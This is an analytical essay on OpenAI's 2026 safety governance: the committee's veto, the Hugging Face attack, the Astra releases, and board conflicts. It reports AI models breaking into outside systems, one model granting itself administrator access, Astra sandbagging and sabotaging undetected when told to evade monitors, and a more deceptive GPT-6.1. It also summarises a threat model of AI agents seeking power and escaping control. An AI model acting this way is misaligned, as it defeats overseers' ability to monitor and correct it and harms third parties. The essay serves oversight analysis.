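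After the attack, OpenAI promised a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their impact. On 28 July it added that it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has not reported any decision by the committee.

The committee also cannot easily oversee this review, because a full review should establish what its own members knew before the attack and whether they asked the right questions. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior, but not the directors' conduct.

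Management took the main measures after the attack. It deactivated the model that had driven most of the attack. It also stopped research in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and restarted that research case by case. The two-week pause in training covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote that the stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

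According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to accept in full, because OpenAI's own post that day named the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments behind the slowdown. OpenAI also later wrote that it had paused training after the incident to secure its systems.

The power to halt a release could not have prevented most of this, because the model behind the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

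### GPT-6 Astra: slowed in August, released in September

OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, which suggests that the company made the decision itself.

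The slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity features.

OpenAI had some good evidence for releasing Astra. It reported that in tests where people tried to trick models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't count the other safeguards around the models. OpenAI also ran tests, modeled on the Hugging Face incident, that gave the models a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

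Some evidence also favored waiting. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. This was a real drawback because OpenAI had just made monitoring one of its main defenses.

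OpenAI stressed that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model from the same family gave itself administrator access to OpenAI's systems in a separate test. Anyone reviewing Astra needed to know about that test and what OpenAI had changed since.

A careful committee could have approved the release on this evidence, since Astra followed safety restrictions much better than the model it replaced. It could also have asked for several more weeks of work on monitoring. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its posts about Astra on 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, so outsiders do not know whether it approved the release or asked for more time. If OpenAI followed the practice Kolter described, the committee carried out a final review. Paul Christiano announced on 9 September,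 six days after the release, that he was joining the committee.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 and the release of GPT-6.2

Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

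This is the strongest example of restraint by management in 2026. No other company had suffered an attack by GPT-6.1, and the political mood did not obviously favor caution. Smith (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* that President Trump was about to put America's AI race "center stage". OpenAI also had more discretion than it would have had after a Critical rating, because the framework's levels measure dangerous capabilities and the poor result came from an alignment test.

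Reuters attributed the explanation to an employee, not the committee. OpenAI's staff run alignment tests on every major model and could have stopped this one before it reached any director, so the news may be unrelated to Christiano's announcement less than three weeks earlier.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so shelving GPT-6.1 delayed its next major release by two months at most. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. It would be most useful to know whether the committee checked that GPT-6.2 no longer had the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1, or relied on management's word.

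### Who decided in each case

In the table, "none reported" means that OpenAI has not described any action by the committee. The committee may still have acted in private.

| Case | Documented committee action | Management action | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two delays before May 2026 | Formally requested both | Did not push back | Which models, when, why and for how long |
| Hugging Face incident, July | Oversaw the review and received briefings afterwards | Ran and resumed the tests; later deactivated the main model and paused some training | Whether the committee knew of the warnings, and whether it asked for any of the new controls |
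| Slowing of GPT-6 Astra, August | None reported | Slowed development under its own framework, then restarted the largest run | Whether the committee asked for the slowdown or approved the restart |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | None reported | Judged the safeguards sufficient and limited some features | What the committee's review found, and whether it set conditions |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | None reported | Dropped the release after alignment tests | Whether the model ever reached the committee |
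| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra, November | None reported | Released the model | Whether the committee checked the problems found in GPT-6.1 |

### Whether the veto works in the background

OpenAI's managers held back several times in 2026. They may have done so because they expected the committee to object, in which case the veto worked without anyone using it, or they may have had other reasons and would have done much the same without a committee.

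Kolter's testimony somewhat supports the first explanation. Managers who have been through two formal delays and many requests for data have learned that the committee reads the results, and they would save time by fixing problems before the final review. GPT-6.1 fits this explanation well, because a model that had failed the company's own alignment tests would have been hard to defend to a committee that now included a well-known alignment researcher.

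But in nearly every case there were other sufficient reasons. OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies publicly demanded more details after the Hugging Face attack. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September former researchers' warnings had gone viral and employees had resigned. Altman talked to staff that month about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power after Astra's launch that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that short of computing power loses less by postponing its next model.

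The US government clearly affected at least one release. Hiscott and colleagues reported that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. There is no similar evidence for Astra. The White House official described OpenAI as informing the administration of a decision the company had already made.

A comparison with Anthropic also counts against the first explanation. In August both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others, although "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic has no nonprofit parent whose committee can halt a release. If companies with different structures respond to the same events in similar ways, the events probably explain more of the response than the structures do.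 OpenAI went further than Anthropic by pausing some of its work. Its committee could be the reason, but OpenAI had also had the worse incident.

OpenAI's silence about the committee also suggests that the committee did not ask for the August pause. In July, when OpenAI needed to reassure people about Hugging Face, it mentioned the committee repeatedly. If the committee had asked for the pause, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, because doing so would have shown two attorneys general that the structure they negotiated was working. The committee's proceedings are confidential, which could explain the silence, but OpenAI described the briefings in July.

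Management probably started the 2026 slowdowns, mainly because of its own rules and the shock of the Hugging Face attack. The committee may well have affected the details, such as which safeguards OpenAI added and how long it tested them. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, Kolter testified, and they settle most questions before the committee's five part-time directors see a model.

Management itself wanted to slow down in all of the 2026 cases, so none of them is a good test of the veto. The veto matters most when management wants to release a model and the committee does not. The two formal requests are the only known occasions when that may have happened, and even then management may have had its own doubts.

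### What would settle the question

Dated records would help most in establishing whether the committee affected Astra's release. If, for example, management had told the committee in mid-August that Astra would be ready on 25 August, and the committee had then asked for more tests of the monitoring system, the committee would be partly responsible for the 3 September release date. If management had proposed 3 September from the start and the committee had approved the plan unchanged, the committee would have had no direct effect.

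Even those records would not show whether managers added safeguards because they knew Kolter would ask about them. Internal messages might show this, and so might a comparison of the safeguards staff proposed for models that were going to the committee and for models that were not.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain, in the first annual report that the agreements with the states require, when and how the committee had delayed models or demanded safeguards. It also asked what part the committee played in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could answer much of this without revealing anything dangerous. For each major model, it could publish the date management approved the release, the date the committee finished its review, and what changed in between.

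In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If they found serious problems in a model that the committee had approved, that would count against the committee. But if they found none, outsiders still could not tell whether to credit the committee or the staff, unless OpenAI also let the assessors see how the decision was made.

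The next clear test of the committee may be a release that attracts little attention. If it delayed an important model when there had been no recent scandal, the government had not asked for a delay and a competitor was about to launch, other explanations for the delay would be much less likely. But outsiders would have to know about the delay. Christiano wrote when he joined the committee that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders cannot yet judge the committee by that standard.

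### Models that never leave the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

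Keeping a model inside the company prevents some harm, because criminals cannot subscribe to a model that OpenAI does not sell. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, an internal prototype did most of the damage.

The committee's clearest power, halting releases, would not apply if OpenAI kept its strongest models internal. If the committee halted a model's release because the model often deceived users, OpenAI could still use thousands of copies of it to write the company's code, run experiments and help train the next model. The model's deceptions could then affect OpenAI's own research, and fewer outsiders could notice them. The halt would also hurt OpenAI less than it seems to, because the company would lose sales but keep the model's help with research.

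Christiano worries most that AI systems will take over AI research and then improve so fast that nobody can keep them under control. This could happen before anyone proposed to release the model involved. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and described the figures as rough statements of his own beliefs. He also noted OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months.

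OpenAI has some rules for this stage. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". With Astra, the company also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. As far as is publicly known, staff and management apply both rules without the committee, which has never publicly exercised its claim to oversee internal use. The new evaluation would be a natural place for it to start. If the committee received the results and could refuse internal use as well as release, it could act on a dangerous model months earlier, and on models that OpenAI never intends to sell.

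## Whether the directors who oversee the company are independent of it

The Safety and Security Committee can restrain the company only if its members are willing to, and three of the five also sit on the company's board, as do most of the Foundation's other directors. The Foundation's directors choose the committee's members, appoint the company's directors and would decide whether the Foundation should ever give up control of the company.

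### Who sits on each board

All nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's eleven-member board. The Foundation's other two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. The *OpenAI Report Card* gave the same count in October 2026, and no change has been reported since.

The last column of the table comes from a list of commercial ties that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026, shortly before Christiano joined.

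| Foundation director | Main role elsewhere | On the company's board | On the safety committee | Listed tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Runs the AI company Sierra | Yes | No | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Runs OpenAI | Yes | No | Investments in OpenAI's suppliers and partners |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Yes | Yes | Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major customer |
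| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founded Global Infrastructure Partners | Yes | No | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank | Yes | No | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY | Yes | No | BNY is a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | No | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general | Yes | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | Yes | None |
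| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon | Observer | Chair | None |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Observer | Yes | Joined after the list |

Before July 2026, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, of whom only Kolter sat only on the Foundation's board and not the company's. Vélez and Vince then joined both boards, which lowered the share of Foundation-only directors from one in eight to one in ten. Christiano then joined only the Foundation's board, which raised the share to two in eleven, or 18%.

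Christiano's arrival made more difference on the committee than on the Foundation's full board. If the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter used to need two of the three members who also sit on the company's board to vote with him. He and Christiano now need only one. On the full board, they still need four.

### One director with two duties

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* quotes Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation on the overlap: "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here." The San Francisco Foundation belongs to the coalition that petitioned California's attorney general.

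A director who sits on both boards and the committee could vote in January for a company business plan that counts on releasing a new model in June. This is an ordinary business decision, so the director is allowed to weigh investors' returns against the mission. If some test results are worrying when the committee reviews the model in May, the same director must decide, considering only the mission, whether to delay the release that the plan depends on. If the committee halts the release and the company's board tries to get around the halt, the Foundation's board could replace the company directors responsible. The director would have a vote on that too, and might be voting on their own seat.

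The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the Foundation's board "overwhelmingly conflicted" between its mission and investors. That overstates the legal conflict in the May decision. The mission-only rule bars directors on either board from considering investors' returns in a safety decision, so both duties require the same thing. The remaining conflict is personal, because the director has approved the plan, knows what a delay would cost, and would have to tell colleagues they were wrong to count on June.

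Some directors also have a legal conflict on matters other than safety. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other services it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. But nine of the board's members also owe a duty to the company, which would bear the cost.

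The Foundation's grants can raise the same problem. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain noted that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses, and worried that the Foundation might be paying for things that OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid for. In a November 2025 statement, the group had also warned that the Foundation could be reluctant to fund research that might reveal costly risks in OpenAI's own models. One partnership is weak evidence of a pattern, but a director on both boards has a duty to both the Foundation and the company, either of which could pay for such work.

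### The case for sharing directors

OpenAI says the two boards overlap because the mission and commercial success should advance together and because it wants "to avoid fragmented governance". Boards with no members in common could pursue different strategies, and the Foundation's directors might learn about problems late. The old nonprofit board supervised the business directly and still learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, so a board one step further away could easily know less.

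Sharing directors also lets people with a duty to the Foundation vote on company decisions that the committee can't veto, such as who should be chief executive and how much to spend on safety research. Kolter and Christiano have no vote on either. If every Foundation director left the company's board, people with no duty to the Foundation would make all of these decisions.

However, the foundation's directors don't need a vote on the company's board to be well informed. The California memorandum guarantees that Kolter, as the committee's chair, can attend the same meetings and receive the same regular information as the company's directors, and OpenAI has made Christiano an observer too. If observers can learn enough to oversee the company, the need for information does not justify nine shared directors.

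The risk of deadlock isn't a strong argument either. The Foundation can end any long dispute between the boards by replacing the company's directors. The committee's veto is meant for disagreements about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Some critics want the foundation to be completely separate from the company. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that he hoped for "a truly independent body". The California coalition wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, as happened with Blue Cross of California in the 1990s, when two foundations received more than $3 billion in stock. Such a foundation would avoid the conflict of interest that shared directors create, but owning stock would not by itself let it stop a model release.

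A smaller change would address much of the problem. If D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman left the company's board but stayed on the committee, three of the committee's five members would sit only on the Foundation's board. Those three could halt a release without the vote of anyone who had approved the company's plans. The company would still share eight directors with the Foundation. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters in October 2025 that the structure's value would depend on who was on the committee, how active they were and "their relationship to OpenAI".

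### The second nonprofit-only director

California and Delaware both required OpenAI to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the recapitalization, but they worded the requirement differently. California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice says the nonprofit's board must have at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board.

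Christiano clearly satisfies Delaware's version. Whether Christiano satisfies California's depends on what "current" means. If it means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives, Christiano counts. If it means someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI seems to have expected such a departure at first, because it wrote that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

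The second reading is more sensible, although the first fits the word "current" a little better. The rule is evidently meant to put more people on the Foundation's board who have no duty to the company, and a newcomer serves that purpose at least as well as someone who has spent years on the company's side. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with relevant expertise. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to OpenAI, also accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

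The *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the timing of Christiano's appointment, which OpenAI announced seven weeks before the deadline, during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. It says the appointment looked more like a public relations move than proactive governance. Public pressure may well have affected the choice, but that would not make Christiano less independent.

The difference between the two versions could matter again if Christiano left. Delaware's description is that the board "will have" at least two such directors, which suggests a lasting obligation. California's could mean that OpenAI only had to reach the required number once, though a state that had negotiated for a second director would be unlikely to accept that reading.

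### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining its board and the committee, and called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". The Foundation did not say in the announcement whether he still owns OpenAI stock from his time as an employee, which could affect his independence.

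Christiano wrote that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He stressed that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing the company's safety practices.

His main worry is that AI will take over AI research. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would make further improvements. He thinks this could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in the almost ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He sees recent incidents as evidence that this is more than theoretical.

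He roughly estimates the risk of losing control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. This implies a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. A committee member who believes this has good reason to accept large commercial losses for a small reduction in risk.

Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. In the meantime, he wants developers to improve their safeguards, slow down when necessary and share evidence about risks. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other directors and OpenAI's leaders took these issues. Having stated his views publicly makes it harder for him to approve a doubtful release quietly, and people would notice if he resigned in protest.

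Reports differed on whether he kept his government job and on his role on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced AI models, in the past tense, and reported that he was joining both of OpenAI's boards. The Foundation's announcement, which is more reliable on both points, describes him in the present tense as a senior technical adviser at the center, and as a non-voting observer on the company's board.

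According to a footnote in the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself as a government adviser from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so he won't help the government test models from OpenAI or its competitors. This removes the most obvious conflict, but the government also loses an experienced evaluator for its tests. The footnote is less clear about whether the recusal covers general safety standards, which would affect OpenAI along with every other developer. If he advises on those, he could be helping to write rules for a company he oversees.

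### Directors who do business with OpenAI

Not For Private Gain lists six of the nine people on the company's board as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The committee is much more independent, because D'Angelo is the only one of the six on it. If the list is complete and Christiano has no such ties, four of the committee's five members have none.

The largest known deals involve suppliers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, citing documents from Musk's lawsuit and press reports, describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chip maker Cerebras, signed about two months after the California memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally held shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company that was in talks to sell power to OpenAI. In total, he holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies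 that do business with OpenAI. Members of Congress and state officials have asked about these holdings.

Altman owns no stock in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), so he doesn't profit directly when its share price rises. This makes his outside investments more important, because he can profit when OpenAI buys from a company he partly owns.

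The *OpenAI Report Card* calls these deals a pattern of self-dealing, but owning shares in a supplier is not enough to prove that. Delaware law lets a company do business with its directors' other companies. It protects such a deal from challenge if the deal is fair to the company, or if directors with no stake in it approve it in good faith, knowing the relevant facts. Any judgment of the Cerebras contract would therefore depend on its price and on whether Altman and D'Angelo took part in approving it.

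The California memorandum requires "robust" conflict of interest policies, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its policy by September 2026. Outsiders therefore don't know when a director with a business tie must be recused, or who decides. The Foundation announced three new directors in 2026, and only the announcement for Christiano mentions a recusal, which concerns his government work.

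These ties would affect safety decisions to different degrees. Cerebras gains if OpenAI needs more computing power. A two-week delay to one model would hardly matter to it, because OpenAI has already signed the contract, but a long pause in training could reduce future orders. Ogunlesi's data center fund has a similar interest. Taylor's tie bears more directly on release decisions, because Sierra, one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners", builds its products on OpenAI's models and benefits when better ones come out. Taylor is not on the committee, but he chairs both boards.

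The two bankers have weaker ties to OpenAI. Their banks, Nubank and BNY, pay OpenAI, and a bank that uses an AI model has its own reasons to want the model to be safe. Vince also has useful experience for this board as a former chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. When the OpenAI Foundation announced the two appointments, it described both men's careers at length but did not mention that their banks were customers.

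The choice of two bankers shows more about the board's priorities than their banks' contracts do. In the nine months after the restructuring, the Foundation's most important remaining power was over safety, yet its first two new directors were experts in finance. Dina interpreted their appointment as the clearest sign yet in OpenAI's governance that the company was preparing to list on the stock market. OpenAI announced the appointments on 21 July, the same day it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but the timing was probably a coincidence, since boards take months to recruit directors.

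### Who decides that a director is independent

The California memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment". This standard is strict because it doesn't require proof that a director's judgment has suffered. But the company's board decides whether each director meets it.

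The board can easily reach the required majority. It has nine members, so five must be independent. Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman have no listed ties, and Altman can't qualify because he is an employee. The board therefore needs to find only two of the other five (Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince) independent. OpenAI has previously described Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent.

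Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this requirement. That seems fair as a warning, but a finding of noncompliance would require showing that at least four of the five directors had ties that could compromise their judgment. The bankers' ties are probably too weak to meet that standard without evidence that their contracts are unusually large or favorable. The case against Taylor is stronger because his company depends on OpenAI's models, and a board that applied the word "could" literally would have trouble calling him independent.

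The memorandum also requires the company to have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, made up only of independent directors. As of September 2026, there was no public confirmation that these committees existed. If the board applies a loose standard of independence, a director with a conflict could help choose future directors or set Altman's pay.

Listing on a stock exchange may not make OpenAI's directors much more independent. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq normally require a majority of independent directors and limit how much business a company can do with an independent director's employer. But they exempt a company from the majority requirement when one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors, so OpenAI would probably qualify for the exemption. The agreements with the two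 states would still be the main reason it needs a majority of independent directors.

It would be better if someone without a seat on the company's board made these decisions. Kolter and Christiano could review each director's ties once a year and publish a short explanation of their conclusions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose at least which directors it considers independent and what standard it applies.

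### What annual training can achieve

The California memorandum requires everyone who sits on both boards to take annual training in the duties they owe each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. Not For Private Gain presumes the training takes place, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed this.

The training can prevent honest mistakes. A director who goes from a company board meeting to a committee meeting the same afternoon needs to know that the revenue forecast from the first is irrelevant to a safety decision in the second. The training could use past decisions to show when the mission-only rule applies and when a director should abstain. It would also make it harder for a director to claim ignorance of the rule, which could help prove that the director broke it knowingly.

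But the memorandum confusingly describes the training as meant to ensure that directors' duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is right for the Foundation's board, and for safety decisions on both boards. In the company's other business, the same directors must also weigh stockholders' financial interests, so a course that taught the memorandum's phrase without this distinction would misstate the law.

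Training can't change what a director owns or has already approved. Not For Private Gain doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart. It is also odd for the company's compliance officer to help teach directors when to restrain the company, though the outside lawyers may make up for this.

Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. Such a lawyer could do more than a yearly course because they could attend the Foundation's meetings and tell directors, before they vote, which duty applies and who should leave the room.

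## The information and staff available to the committee

Even a director with no business ties to OpenAI depends on the company for nearly everything they know about a new model. If the Safety and Security Committee never hears of a danger, it has no reason to use its veto.

An accurate briefing can still mislead directors if it leaves out which tests the monitoring covered. OpenAI's automated monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so a director who read only how often the monitors caught misbehavior would have been too confident. Warnings are also more useful when they arrive early enough to allow more testing, such as two months before a launch, because a warning the night before leaves little choice except to halt the release or let it go ahead.

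Who briefs the committee also matters. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. This is one witness's account, and it concerns a board inside the company. But Murati, as a senior executive, could ask the lawyers herself, and a part-time director is much less able to check what the chief executive says.

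Helen Toner, who sat on the nonprofit's board until 2023, testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026). She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. At that time, no agreement with a state guaranteed the directors information.

### What the chair has a right to see

Under paragraph 10 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He must receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about AI safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice secured nearly identical terms.

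Both rights depend on what management tells the company's board. If a safety team found that a model deliberately fails some of its tests, and management dealt with the problem without informing the board, paragraph 10 would not entitle Kolter to learn of the finding. It protects him if directors want to exclude him, as their observer, from a discussion, but not if managers keep the directors uninformed, which was Toner's complaint.

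The committee can also ask the company for information, though directors can't request a document they don't know exists. It has a strong argument that the company must answer, because its authority to oversee and review safety practices would mean little if it couldn't see test results. Kolter testified that requests for more data had delayed several models, which suggests that the committee does ask and that the company waits for it to finish its review.

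According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), besides the briefings before major releases, the committee would get regular reports on technical assessments of "current and future models" and on monitoring after release, and would regularly meet people from the safety and security teams. The meetings may be the most useful of these, because staff can mention doubts that their managers left out of a report. There is no public information on how often the committee meets, or how long before a launch it receives the assessment results.

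Employees who distrust their managers can also use an anonymous hotline, but reports of possible violations go mainly to OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams. Some may also go to the board's audit committee. A researcher who thinks management is playing down a bad test result would do better to reach Kolter directly, and OpenAI could easily give staff a confidential way to do so.

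### The Support and Services Agreement

Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum requires a contract, the Support and Services Agreement, under which the company must give the Foundation the help it reasonably needs, free of charge. This help includes employees, advanced research, AI models and software tools. The company can't end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent, and the Foundation's board settles disputes over what the Foundation needs.

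Under these terms, if the Foundation's board decided it needed ten engineers and access to every unreleased model to oversee the company, the company would have little ground to refuse. Access to research and intellectual property must preserve their value, but strict confidentiality rules should satisfy that condition.

The agreement gives these rights to the Foundation, not to the committee. If Kolter wanted ten engineers and management offered two, the full Foundation board would decide, and a large majority of its directors also sit on the company's board.

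Borrowed employees would also still work for the company. An engineer who spent three months finding faults in a colleague's safety tests would then return to work with that colleague, under managers who decide the engineer's pay and promotions. The agreement is therefore more useful for getting access to models and records than for building an independent staff.

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this part of the memorandum in September 2026. The agreement was not public, and the group saw no sign that the Foundation had the people it needed. But the company has to supply only what the Foundation reasonably requires. If the Foundation's directors never asked for help with oversight, the company may have complied with the contract, and the directors would be at fault.

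### Who works for the committee

As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The best-known recruits run grant programs. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba leads the one on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen leads the one on life sciences. The Foundation published an appeal for recruits in August. In October, its home page still presented its work as three "priority programs", on life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy.

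If the Foundation had hired an analyst for the committee, OpenAI would probably have announced it, because it was eager to mention the committee after the Hugging Face attack and a new oversight team would have been reassuring news. Still, the Foundation could have hired one without announcing it.

The Foundation also had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain argues that this was probably limiting its oversight, and recommends an independent chief executive who knows about safety as well as philanthropy. A chief executive who only managed grants would do little for the committee, but one responsible for oversight could hire staff, press the company for records and follow a model for months before the directors had to decide on it.

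Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, seems to see the Foundation's work more narrowly. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

Not For Private Gain took Taylor's answer as a worrying sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the Foundation as an overseer. The answer was partly accurate, since he was asked about research rather than who supervises the company, and the group accepts that the nonprofit isn't meant to do safety research itself. But the phrase "ensures safety" leaves out the committee, which can overrule the company on safety. Taylor's view matters because his board decides what help the Foundation needs.

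The company has far more people working on safety than the committee does. Lopatto and Field reported that Kolter said roughly 200 employees do this work. Separate teams build guardrails, measure dangerous capabilities, train models to follow human values, write the rules for models' behavior and investigate problems. If each of the committee's five members spent one day a week on committee work, which is only a guess, their combined time would equal that of one full-time employee.

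The Foundation can easily afford more specialists. Ten of them at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million, or 1% of the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in the year from March 2026.

### Whether directors can rely on the company's experts

Directors of large organizations rely on other people's work. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from a corporation's staff, or from experts it chose with reasonable care. OpenAI's researchers know its models better than any newcomer could, and many of them presumably want the committee to hear bad news. Kolter and Christiano have the technical background to notice when an answer is evasive. A separate staff would reduce the committee's dependence on the company but not end it, because that staff would also have to get most of its data from the same 200 people.

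Even an honest safety team has to choose which tests to run and which results to present first. Its members know that management decides whether they keep their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, colleagues who brief the committee may have become more careful about what they say.

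The committee's dependence on the company's staff matters more for some questions than others. It can probably trust them on how often a model refuses a dangerous request, because the number is easy to reproduce and a false one would be embarrassing. It has much less reason to rely on them about management's own conduct, such as whether someone ignored a warning or cut a test short to meet a launch date.

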